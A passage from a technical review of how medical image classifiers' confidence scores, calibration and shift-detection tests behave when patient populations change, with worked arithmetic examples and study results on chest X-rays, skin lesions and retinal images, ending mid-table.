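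The referral rate is 20% in both groups, so it does not reveal that errors among the accepted predictions have risen from 40 to 200. The radiologists might notice that the classifier is wrong in 40% of the children they see, compared with 30% of the adults, but that difference is much smaller than the fivefold increase among the cases nobody reads. A radiologist who also read a random 100 of the accepted children's images would expect to find about 25 errors, compared with five at the adult error rate.

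The 0.90 threshold was arbitrary, but a *risk–coverage curve* shows the results for every threshold. It plots the error rate among accepted predictions (the risk) against the share of predictions accepted (the coverage), starting with the most confident. Reducing coverage from 100% to 80% lowers the risk from 10% to 5% for the adults, but only from 28% to 25% for the children. The children's curve is nearly flat, so referring their least confident cases barely reduces the error rate among the rest.

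The area under this curve (AURC) is the risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is about 6% for the adults and 25% for the children. The AURC depends on both how often the classifier is wrong and how well its confidence ranks its errors, so a rise in the AURC alone is not enough to tell which of the two has worsened.

### What confidence can do without a shift

High confidence can be a strong sign that a prediction is right when the test images resemble the training images. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a model that receives a medical image, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability. They trained and tested it on separate parts of the same four collections. The model answered 62.3% of the 36,286 test questions correctly. On the 14.4% of questions where it was most confident, it was right 92.7% of the time.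 Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.062.

To reach that accuracy, the model would have to refer about six out of seven questions to a clinician. Many of these are questions it gets right, since its accuracy on the referred questions works out at about 57%. The test also differs from a hospital's routine work, because 92% of the questions concern figures from biomedical papers. It includes 624 children's chest X-rays, but they don't represent an age shift because the model had trained on 4,698 images from the same collection.

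### The silent-failure benchmark

In 2023, *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* tested whether this ordering holds under shift. The researchers compared nine ways of scoring confidence on four kinds of medical image. The simplest was softmax confidence. Others included *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs an image through the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the results, and networks with an extra output trained to predict when the network's prediction is wrong.

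The researchers created three kinds of shift. They corrupted images with blur, noise, distortion or brightness changes. They held out entire hospitals, or batches of microscope images, to imitate new sites. They also held out variants of a disease, such as lung nodules with spiky edges or certain keratoses (rough, scaly patches of skin), to create what is called manifestation shift. None of the shifts was based on age, but manifestation shift is probably the closest equivalent.

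The table gives the AURC in per cent for plain softmax confidence, with the best result among the nine methods in brackets.

| Images | No shift | Corrupted | New site or batch | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 (14.4) | 18.6 (17.9) | 23.1 (22.1) | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.9 (0.9) | 0.8 (0.8) | 49.3 (45.5) |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3 (7.5) | 55.6 (54.3) | 32.4 (31.8) | – |
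| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 (4.0) | 8.2 (7.1) | – | 12.1 (11.5) |

The skin-lesion classifier had almost no silent failures on familiar variants, but its AURC was 49% on unseen ones. This means that nearly half of the predictions it would have accepted were wrong, averaged over all confidence cut-offs. A classifier that guessed between two diagnoses and assigned random confidence scores would do about as badly. The same kind of shift raised the AURC for lung nodules by only about five percentage points, so the effect depends heavily on which variant is missing from the training data.

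A better scoring method would not have helped much. Even a developer who knew in advance which of the nine methods would do best would have gained less than four points in any shifted test. In practice the developer has to choose using source data, and that choice could be a poor one after a shift. One method was clearly the best for lung nodules without a shift, with an AURC of 4.0 compared with 6.7 for plain softmax, but it was worse than plain softmax on corrupted nodule images and unseen variants. Another method was the best of the nine on unseen skin lesions and the worst on unseen lung nodules.

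The effect of Monte Carlo dropout varied even within one kind of shift, making the scores less useful on darkened chest X-rays and more useful on brightened ones. It was slightly better than plain softmax overall, but the researchers concluded that no method was reliable enough for clinical use.

Researchers mapped the features that neural networks had computed for each image to find out why some wrong predictions received high confidence scores. At one hospital left out of training, some malignant skin lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and their features lay deep among those of benign lesions. A confidence score calculated from such features has little chance of flagging the mistake. But most of the high-confidence errors lay near the boundary between the two diagnoses, where confidence should have been low. Better scores might catch some of those.

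An earlier study, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022), compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets without a shift and found none consistently better than plain softmax at detecting errors. Ensembles, which had the best calibration on Ovadia and colleagues' distorted photographs, made the classifiers more accurate but did not consistently improve error detection once the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study also found that better calibration does not necessarily lead to better error detection. Outside medicine, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found plain softmax the best method overall in a large comparison that included shifts.

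### Newer tests at new hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a more recent test on chest X-rays in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on the NIH collection, then examined 303,768 decisions by each network on images from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

Each finding had its own operating point t, so they measured confidence as the distance between the score p and that operating point, on a scale of log-odds:

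margin = | ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(t / (1 − t)) |

At an operating point of 15%, a positive report with a score of 0.20 has a margin of 0.35, and one with a score of 0.95 has a margin of 4.7.

Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive reports were wrong, depending on the network and the site. For DenseNet-121, the failure-detection AUROC among positive reports was 0.65 at the NIH, 0.61 at Stanford and 0.69 in Hanoi. Confidence was a weak guide to errors even at the training hospital, and moving to a new hospital did not consistently make it worse. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the positive reports reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, so many confident reports were still wrong.

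Stanford's patients were older, with a median age of 62, compared with 48 at the NIH and 52 in Hanoi, though ages are known for only some of the Stanford and Hanoi images. Age may not be the reason for the lower figure at Stanford, because the vision transformer showed hardly any drop there, and the hospitals also differ in how they take X-rays and label findings.

Confidence scores distinguished errors from correct predictions better when DenseNet-121 did not report a finding than when it did. For unreported findings, the failure-detection AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.84, because missed findings tended to score just below the operating point.

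Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps, such as those from Grad-CAM, could expose the remaining errors. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to a confidence-based error detector from the training hospital never raised the failure-detection AUROC by more than about 0.01. Networks usually respond to something in the chest when they produce false positives, as they do when they are correct.

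Skin photographs gave similar figures. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* describes patients who send several photographs, some of which the classifier gets right and others wrong. Of the signals that needed no extra labelled data, confidence was the best at distinguishing the two groups, but its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.70. Picking the photograph with the highest confidence score raised the average F1 score by 3.7 points, compared with the roughly 20 points that would have come from picking a correctly classified photograph whenever one existed.

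*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) tests how much a chest X-ray prediction changes when the image is slightly altered. Classifiers missed more disease in the images whose predictions changed most, even when confidence was high.

An image's features can change in many ways without changing the confidence score. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses some of those changes to judge how typical an image is of its predicted class. Combining this measure with softmax confidence matched or improved on softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests under shift, the most consistent improvement of any method described here. But the tests used everyday photographs, and the improvement may not carry over to an age shift in X-rays, particularly if a child's features look typical of the wrong diagnosis.

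### Comparisons by age

The skin-lesion study by Mehta and colleagues still comes closest to testing this ordering by age. Discarding uncertain predictions narrowed the accuracy gap between older and younger patients after ordinary training, but widened it after balanced training (7,251 images from each group). The test set had equal numbers from both groups, so different sample sizes do not explain these results.

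The gap in overall accuracy was below about four percentage points, but results for individual diagnoses could be very different. For dermatofibroma, a benign growth with few images in the collection, accuracy in one age group fell as the researchers discarded more of the balanced model's uncertain predictions. The more confident predictions were wrong more often, so a referral rule would have kept the worse ones. With so few images, a handful of predictions could cause this reversal.

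Other researchers compare calibration between age groups. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) uses the difference in ECE as one of its measures of fairness. The small-sample bias described earlier can produce such a difference by itself. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has a confidence of about 0.90 on every image, and its predictions are sorted into ten bins of equal size. With 10,000 adults, each bin holds 1,000 predictions, and its accuracy typically differs from 90% by about 0.8 percentage points. With 100 children, each bin holds ten predictions, and the typical difference is about seven points. The ECE would be roughly 0.008 for adults and 0.07 for children, although the classifier is equally well calibrated for both. Researchers can check for this bias by drawing many random samples of 100 adults and calculating the ECE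 of each.

The number of diseased patients in a subgroup also matters for calibration. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) compared calibration between patients with and without a chest drain, between X-ray machines and between the sexes. Every classifier was miscalibrated to some degree. Miscalibration was worst for pneumothorax in a Spanish collection, where the most miscalibrated subgroup also had the fewest positive cases. Young children in a mostly adult collection would often have few positive cases too.

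Pooling age groups can create the opposite problem by making confidence scores look more useful than they are. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) shows a similar problem with pooling hospitals, in programs that outline organs on MRI scans. An error detector can look strong simply because it gives worse scores to scans from the harder hospitals, while missing the failures within each hospital.

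The same could happen with age. Suppose a classifier gives every adult a confidence of 0.95 and is right for 90% of them, and gives every child 0.80 and is right for 72%. Within each group, the failure-detection AUROC is 0.5 because every patient has the same score. Pooling 1,000 patients from each group raises it to 0.65, about the same as Chapagai and colleagues found for chest X-rays. The pooled figure would suggest that confidence identifies individual errors, but it is above 0.5 only because the classifier gives children lower scores and is wrong about them more often.

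### How people respond to a displayed score

A confident mistake does the most harm if people rely on the score. The experiments below show how a displayed number changes what people do, though none of them varied the patients' ages.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), participants diagnosed breast cancer using a system that was right about 80% of the time. When it displayed low confidence, they trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer to make a diagnosis. When it displayed high confidence, trust and agreement did not change significantly, but performance was slightly worse (coefficient −0.015, p = 0.02), which the researchers attribute to possible over-reliance. Low confidence had no significant effect on performance, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

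If this pattern holds more widely, confidence scores help mainly by making people slow down when the score is low. When a classifier is wrong about a child but its score stays at 0.95, the score gives them no reason to slow down.

Showing experts an uncertainty score does not always stop them from accepting a wrong prediction. In a study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's predictions on images of blood cells, with an uncertainty score beside each prediction. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses (40%). This figure combines wrong predictions that had high uncertainty scores with others that had low ones, and it is a rough estimate because there were only five experts.

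The meaning of the displayed number can also be unclear. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment on X-rays of joints in which the AI's "confidence" is not the probability that its prediction is correct. Participants first make their own diagnosis and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale, then see the AI's prediction, score and heatmap, and finally confirm or change their answer. Recording both answers lets researchers distinguish mistakes participants had already made from those they made after seeing the AI's advice.

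Laypeople also respond to such scores. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, showed 192 members of the public simulated results from health apps for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease. Participants put more trust in results with a high "confidence score" and were more willing to base a medical decision on them. The score measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the input resembled the training data, not softmax confidence. Participants might well have put the same trust in an inflated softmax score with the same label.

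## Can a change in patients' ages be detected without diagnoses?

A hospital can often detect a change in its patients' ages without knowing any diagnoses. If the scans come with ages, comparing the ages directly is the easiest and most sensitive method. If they don't, statistical tests can compare the images or the classifier's scores, but these tests usually need more scans and can't show that age is the cause. Researchers have tried these tests mostly on changes in sex, scanner or image quality, and only a few have tried them on age.

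### Comparing recorded ages

Suppose that 30% of the patients in a hospital's validation data were over 70, but 45% of its latest 200 patients are. If the mix of ages had not changed, the share in a random sample of 200 would typically differ from 30% by

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.0324

or about three percentage points. The observed difference is much larger:

z = (0.45 − 0.30) / 0.0324 = 4.6

Researchers usually consider a change significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance only 5% of the time. A value of 4.6 would occur by chance far less than once in 10,000 samples. A share of 37% would be significant with 200 patients, but with 20 patients even 45% would not be, since z would be only 1.5. The calculation assumes that the validation set is much larger than 200 patients and that each patient counts only once.

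A single cut-off at 70 misses changes elsewhere, for example if patients in their twenties replace patients in their fifties. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the whole range of ages. For every age a, it takes the share of patients who are that age or younger in the source population, Fₛ(a), and in the target population, Fₜ(a). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |Fₛ(a) − Fₜ(a)|

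In the example, D is at least 0.15, because 70% of the validation patients are aged 70 or under, compared with 55% of the new ones. With 200 new patients, a D of about 0.10 is significant.

Neither test is much use for detecting a few children. Six toddlers among 200 patients produce a gap of only 0.03. If developers validated a classifier only on adults, a rule that flags every patient under 18 would work better than any statistical test.

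Patients' ages can't be compared if nobody has kept them. *CheXstray* (2022) describes applying a monitoring system to 5,856 children's chest X-rays that came with labels but no other information about the patients. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, the system normally combines the data stored with each image, the classifier's probabilities and features of the image itself into one measure of drift. For the children's X-rays, the researchers had to rely mainly on the image features, which came from an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them.

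Monitoring recorded ages also misses any change that leaves the ages the same. A new scanner may alter every image, or a winter outbreak may make pneumonia more common at every age. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that monitoring patient records only catches changes in recorded attributes and does not detect prevalence shift. They suggest that a second model could estimate missing attributes from the images. To estimate age, that model would need children in its training data, or it could misjudge the ages of the patients a hospital most needs to find.

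### Why each image can look normal

A hospital that doesn't know its patients' ages could use *out-of-distribution detection*, which scores how unlike the training data each image is. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) tested this on children's X-rays in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They trained a network on the NIH collection to tell healthy chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and averaged the network's features over the training images. They then measured how closely each new image's features matched that average, and flagged the image if the match was more than three standard deviations from its usual value.

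The detector flagged 85% of the children's X-rays, but also 15% of the images it should have accepted. On a day with four children among 100 patients, it would flag about three of the children and 14 of the adults. It also flagged 85% of images from PadChest, a mostly adult collection from Spain, so a flag could just as easily be caused by a different hospital as by a different age.

A change in the mix of familiar ages is even harder to detect this way. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm trained on people of all ages but then used mainly on elderly patients. The share of elderly patients has risen, but no single X-ray of an 80-year-old is unusual, because the training data contain many like it.

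Suppose a detector flags 4% of images from patients aged 70 or under and 7% of those from older patients. If the share of older patients rises from 30% to 45%, the flagged share rises from 4.9% to 5.4%. In 200 scans, that is about one extra flag, too few to notice. But testing the recorded ages of the same 200 patients against the original 30% share would give a z-score of 4.6.

Koch and colleagues therefore recommend testing whole groups of images. Their group tests found such changes in a synthetic example and in microscope images of tissue, but the researchers did not test for a change in age.

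### Adding up small daily changes

One way to use a group is to average the similarity scores of each day's images and track the average over time. Zamzmi and colleagues did this with a *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), a method that factories use to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. In its simplest form, for a measure x that rises when something changes,

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

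where xᵢ is the average on day i, μ is its normal value and k is a small allowance for random variation. The total S stays near zero as long as nothing changes, and an alarm sounds when it passes a set limit.

Suppose the allowance is half a standard deviation of the daily average and the limit is four standard deviations. If the daily average rises by one standard deviation and stays there, S grows by about half a standard deviation a day and passes the limit on the ninth day. A rule that flags single days three standard deviations above normal would have about a 2% chance of flagging any given day.

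Zamzmi and colleagues simulated 60 days with 100 X-rays a day and raised the share of children to 3–5% on day 31. They report that CUSUM detected the change within a day, but it had raised false alarms before then, which makes the quick detection less impressive. They suggest that this happened because their children's X-rays range from infants to 18-year-olds, some of whom look like adults. This explanation is doubtful because the collection has the same 5,856 X-rays as the one from Guangzhou that Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues used, where the children were aged one to five. Children who looked like adults would also be more likely to delay an alarm than to cause an early one.

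The researchers themselves warn against concluding that age caused the alarm, since the children's images also came from a different hospital.

### Three tests for comparing groups

A daily average reduces each image to one number. More general *two-sample tests* check for any difference between two sets of data, and researchers have mainly used three kinds on medical images.

#### Distances between image features

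The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures whether images resemble others in their own group more than they resemble images in the other group. A network first turns each image into a list of features z. A *kernel* then converts the distance between two images into a similarity between 0 and 1:

κ(z, z′) = e^(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ)

Identical features give 1, and very different ones give almost 0. Researchers commonly set σ to the median distance between the images. The estimate of the squared MMD is

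MMD² = (average κ within source) + (average κ within target) − 2 × (average κ between source and target)

If the average similarity is 0.50 within the source images, 0.54 within the target images and 0.48 between the two groups, the result is 0.50 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08.

To find out whether an MMD of 0.08 is large, the researcher pools all the images, splits them at random into two new groups of the original sizes and calculates the MMD again. The researcher repeats this, say, 999 times, a procedure called a *permutation test*. If only four of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 999) = 0.005, and the original two groups probably differ.

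The MMD can miss any change that the features don't capture. Roschewitz and colleagues tried to detect a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in a set of chest X-rays. Features from the diagnostic classifier failed even with large samples, perhaps because finding pneumonia requires little information about a patient's sex. Features from *self-supervised* networks, which learn to describe images without any labels, worked much better. They detected 85% of the tested changes in the sex ratio with 250 new images and 100% with 1,000. Networks trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than those trained on medical images.

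#### A classifier that tells old data from new

A second test trains a new network to guess whether each image comes from the source or the target population. The researcher keeps some images from both groups out of training and uses them for the test. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), Koch, Schürch and colleagues use the statistic

t = (average f over source images) − (average f over target images)

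where f is the network's raw output, which is higher for images it takes to be from the source. If the two populations are the same, the network has nothing to learn, and t should be close to zero on the held-out images. A permutation test then shows whether t is larger than chance would produce.

This test learns which features matter, so it can find differences that ready-made features miss. However, it needs enough images from the new patients to train on, and the hospital must train a new network for each batch it checks. With too few images, the network may not learn a real but subtle difference. It may also learn an irrelevant one, such as a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays.

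#### Comparing the classifier's scores

The third approach needs no new network. It collects the diagnostic classifier's scores for the source and target patients and runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores for each diagnosis, as with the ages above.

A classifier with 14 diagnoses needs 14 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a diagnosis counts as changed only if its p-value is 0.0036 or less. This keeps false alarms rare but makes small changes harder to detect. The correction also covers only one round of testing, so a hospital that repeated the procedure every day at the 5% level could still expect up to 18 false alarms a year.

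Comparing all the scores can reveal changes that cancel out in mean confidence, but the test cannot detect a change in patients' ages that leaves the distribution of scores the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 adults and 1,000 children, both groups had the same confidence scores despite the difference in accuracy. If their disease scores also match, D is zero, and including more patients would not help the test detect the change.

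Koch and colleagues produced a milder version of this in their 2023 paper, using handwritten digits. In the source data, half the images had a rectangle covering part of the digit, and in the target data all of them did. The digit classifier's accuracy was 95.2% on the source images and 91.9% on the target images. A version of the MMD and a network trained to tell the two sets apart both detected the change reliably with 100 images. The test on scores rarely detected it, even with 500.

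Roschewitz and colleagues found the same weakness in chest X-rays, where the score test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women, no better than the rate of about 5% that false alarms alone would produce. When the mix of scanners used for mammograms changed, the score test detected 25% of changes with 250 examinations, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

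### How many images the tests need

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared the three approaches on 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. They first trained a classifier to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. It found between 50% and 79% of the cases needing referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could greatly change the share of cases it finds.

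The researchers then simulated extreme shifts by taking source images from all patients and target images from only one group, such as patients with other eye diseases. They repeatedly drew samples and counted how often each test detected the difference, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the detection rates with 50, 100 and 500 test images per group, after training on 1,000 images. This version of MMD also trained a network to find the most useful features.

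| Patients or images in the target data | Classifier telling old from new | MMD with trained features |
|---|---|---|
| With other eye diseases | 97%, 100%, 100% | 26%, 40%, 100% |
| One ethnic group | 72%, 84%, 93% | 34%, 35%, 100% |
| Lower image quality | 47%, 81%, 100% | 12%, 15%, 42% |
| Women only | 4%, 8%, 4% | 9%, 12%, 18% |

The classifier test was usually the best of the three. Part of its advantage could have come from larger images, since the MMD test used 96 × 96 pixel images instead of 512 × 512 to save memory. When both tests used the small images, the classifier test still did better on most shifts, but not on the change in sex. Detection also depended on the type of network. With 500 test images, a large network detected the lower image quality every time, while a network with only four convolutional layers detected it 18% of the time.

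A change in sex was much harder to detect, even when every target patient was a woman. The classifier test needed 30,000 training images to detect it 79% of the time. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, so the signs are presumably subtle. Testing the diagnostic scores could not detect the change in sex, although it worked well for patients with other eye diseases, probably because those diseases affect the scores.

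Shifts towards groups that were rare in the source data were the easiest to detect. For Asian patients and patients of African descent, the classifier test reached a perfect detection rate with 500 training images. For Latin American patients, who already made up about 70% of the source data, it needed 2,000 to come close. Koch and colleagues did not test age, but the same should hold, so that a ward full of toddlers would be far easier to distinguish from a mostly adult collection than a ward full of 70-year-olds.

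#### The test on adults' ages

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) changed the mix of patients' ages in experiments with 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults at a hospital system near Toronto and a classifier for 14 findings. One test applied the MMD to features from an autoencoder, another to the classifier's 14 scores, and a third combined the two.

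The source set was a sample of 4,000 images with the hospital's normal mix of patients. For the target set, the researchers replaced a fraction of the images in such a sample with images of patients from a single group. The combined test detected the change when 5% of the images came from extra patients aged 18–35, but only at 30% for patients aged 65 and over.

The researchers could not explain this difference, but simple arithmetic accounts for part of it. If a group already makes up a share π of the patients, replacing a fraction e of the images with that group gives

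new share = (1 − e) · π + e

Patients aged 18–35 made up 6% of the hospital's patients, so adding 5% raised their share by 4.7 percentage points, to 10.7%. Patients aged 65 and over made up 62%, so adding 30% raised their share by 11.4 points, to 73.4%. The test was therefore about two and a half times as sensitive to the younger group, rather than the six times suggested by comparing 5% with 30%. Younger adults' chests may look more distinctive, but the study does not show this.

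The image test was slower than a test on recorded ages would be. A z-test on the ages would have at least an 80% chance of detecting either change with about 250 patients, if the hospital already knew its normal age mix. Kore and colleagues used 4,000 images in each set, which a small hospital might need months to collect. They tried smaller samples with a rise in the share of men. The test never detected that rise with 500 images, even when they had replaced half of the set with images of men. With 4,000 images, it detected the rise once 40% were replacements.

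The test on the classifier's scores was nearly as sensitive as the combined test here, whereas in Roschewitz and colleagues' chest X-rays it missed nearly all the changes in sex, possibly because Kore's classifier had 14 scores, while theirs detected only pneumonia. A patient's age or sex is more likely to affect at least one of 14 findings than any one particular finding.

The classifier's average AUROC barely changed in most of these experiments, so a hospital that treated every alarm as a loss of accuracy would often have been wrong. The average also stayed stable when COVID-19 reached the hospital in 2020. A hospital that tracked only this average would have missed the new disease, which the combined test detected after a delay.

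### Is it the disease or the images?

After detecting a shift, a hospital still needs to know what changed to decide how to respond. If only the prevalence of a disease has changed, adjusting the classifier's scores may be enough, but the same adjustment can make calibration worse if the images have changed. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore designed a procedure to distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift.

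It begins with two tests, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores and an MMD test on self-supervised features. The score test is better at finding changes in prevalence, and the feature test is better at finding changes in the images. If either detects a shift, the procedure continues as follows:

1. Estimate the prevalence among the new patients from the classifier's scores.
2. Resample the source images, whose diagnoses are known, so that they have the same prevalence.
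3. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause was prevalence shift alone.
4. If it remains, the images have changed. Compare the scores again too. If the scores differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well. Otherwise the procedure reports covariate shift alone.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, repeating each experiment 200 times. With 500 test images (or 250 mammography examinations), they correctly identified prevalence shift in 91% of cases on average and covariate shift in 87%. When the prevalence of pneumonia and the share of women changed together, they correctly identified the combined shift in 75% of cases.

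These experiments covered sex, scanners and clinics, but not age. An age shift would usually be a mixture, and it could upset the first step. The simplest way to estimate prevalence uses the share of patients whom the classifier flags:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The classifier in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, flagged 13.75% of the younger adults. For that group, the formula gives a prevalence of (0.1375 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 5%, which is correct. Now suppose the patients are young children, none of whom has the disease, and specificity drops to 74% because of their anatomy. The classifier flags 26% of them, and the formula gives a prevalence of 21%. Roschewitz and colleagues use a more refined method based on all the scores, but it also depends on sick and healthy patients each looking the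 same as before.

The procedure also cannot distinguish a change of patients from a change of scanner, since both count as covariate shift, and it has no category for concept shift. If it flags a change in the images, someone still has to check the patients' ages, the equipment and the way staff take the X-rays.

### Does an alarm mean harm?

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes three properties of a shift. A shift is *detectable* if a statistical test finds it, *task-relevant* if it affects information the classifier uses, and *harmful* if it worsens a particular measure of performance.

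The researchers took two published DenseNet-121 classifiers, one trained on X-rays from Stanford and the other on X-rays from Boston, and applied them to images from the NIH collection. They looked at five findings, including an enlarged heart. They then altered 2,000 test images in ten ways, such as brightening, blurring, rotating or covering the centre, each at three strengths, which gave 30 conditions for each classifier. To test for a shift, they compared 200 altered images with 200 unaltered reference images, using the MMD on either the network's features or its five raw outputs.

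The feature test detected 97% of the altered sets, and the output test detected 52%. On unaltered sets, both had false-alarm rates of 3–7%. However, a further experiment showed that the feature test can raise an alarm when the classifier's predictions have not changed, so it is not clearly the better test.

#### A change that cannot affect the diagnosis

The last layer of such a network calculates its outputs z from the features h by a weighted sum:

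z = Wh + b

Some changes in the features have no effect on this sum. For example, if an output is simply h₁ + h₂, raising h₁ by one and lowering h₂ by one leaves it unchanged. In general, any change δ for which Wδ = 0 gives

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b

These networks have 1,024 features but only 18 outputs, seven of which are effectively inactive. The features can therefore move in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any output. The researchers moved them in one of these directions by three different amounts in each classifier. The feature test detected all six changes, the output test detected none, and the Brier score changed only by rounding error. The feature test's alarms were correct, because the features had changed, but no patient would have received a different diagnosis.

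In a typical condition, about 87% of the squared change in the features caused by altering the images was in directions that could not affect the five outputs.

The feature test can also miss changes that do affect the outputs. Badea and colleagues repeated the experiment with two smaller networks of different designs and shifted the networks' outputs by three amounts. The output test detected the two larger shifts in both networks, while the feature test detected none of the shifts. A hospital that used only one of the tests would miss some kinds of change.

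#### Predicting which changes do harm

The researchers also measured how well different signals predicted a rise in the Brier score. For each signal, they estimated its relation to the rise from nine kinds of image alteration in one classifier, then predicted the rise for the tenth kind in the other classifier. The average change in the predicted probabilities worked best, with a typical error of 0.007. Always guessing the average rise gave an error of 0.015, and the two feature-based signals did no better.

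The ranking reversed for other measures. In predicting the loss of AUROC, the MMD on features had an error about 40% smaller than guessing the average loss, while the average change in probabilities had an error 63% larger. The expected calibration error improved in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and condition, so whether a shift is harmful depends on which measure the hospital cares about.

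The evidence is limited, most importantly because all 30 conditions were artificial alterations, which Badea and colleagues say do not reproduce a real change of patients. The researchers also continued with both original classifiers even though their average AUROCs were below the preset minimum of 0.75. The two additional networks passed a separate quality check and showed the same separation between features and outputs.

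The researchers compared the same patients before and after each alteration, so the diagnoses stayed the same and the scores should have too. But when younger adults replace older ones, fewer patients are ill and a good classifier's scores should fall, so an alarm from the output test could mean that the classifier is working properly. If the new patients are toddlers, scores similar to those of the earlier patients could hide many false positives.

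If only the features have changed, Badea and colleagues recommend that staff investigate the equipment, the image processing and where the patients come from. They recommend sending more cases to a doctor, recalibrating the classifier or withdrawing it only with further evidence, such as a change in the outputs that reliably predicts harm, or diagnoses that arrive later. None of the tests in this section measures how much accuracy has been lost, which requires a different kind of estimate.

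## Can confidence scores reveal how far accuracy has fallen?

Confidence scores can reveal a loss of accuracy only if the scores change when accuracy falls. They can show the size of the loss correctly only if predictions at each level of confidence are also right about as often as before. Several methods of *label-free performance estimation* use a classifier's outputs to estimate its accuracy on new patients without their diagnoses. These methods work well on new patients from the validation hospital and fairly well after some changes of scanner or clinic. None of the imaging studies below tested them on a change in patients' ages, so their reliability under age shift can only be inferred.

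### Three estimators

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the mean confidence of the new patients. Researchers call this method *average confidence*. With cᵢ for the confidence of the prediction for patient i, and n for the number of new patients,

estimated accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

This goes wrong if the classifier was overconfident from the start. *Difference of confidences* (DoC), which *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* introduced, therefore starts from the accuracy in the validation data and subtracts any fall in mean confidence:

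estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (validation mean confidence − new mean confidence)

If validation accuracy was 85% and mean confidence has fallen from 0.90 to 0.84, DoC gives 79%.

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) counts images instead of averaging scores. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed it as a method with two steps:

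1. In the validation data, find the threshold τ for which the share of images with confidence above τ equals the accuracy.
2. Among the new patients, take the share of images with confidence above τ as the estimated accuracy.

In the earlier example of 1,000 adults and 1,000 children, the classifier gave 800 images in each group a confidence of 0.95 and the other 200 a confidence of 0.70. It was right for 90% of the adults and 72% of the children. Average confidence is 0.90 in both groups, so DoC gives an estimated accuracy for the children of 0.90 − (0.90 − 0.90) = 0.90. For ATC, 900 of the 1,000 adult images must lie above the threshold, to match the 90% accuracy for adults. These are all 800 images at 0.95 and half of the 200 at 0.70, chosen at random because their scores are tied. (Real scores rarely tie like this.) The children's images have the same scores, so ATC also gives an estimate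 of 0.90.

The first row of the table shows this result. In the other two rows, the classifier gives the children's images lower confidence scores, and there are 500 images at each level.

| Children's scores | Right at 0.95 and at 0.70 | True accuracy | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 at 0.95, 200 at 0.70 | 75%, 60% | 72% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
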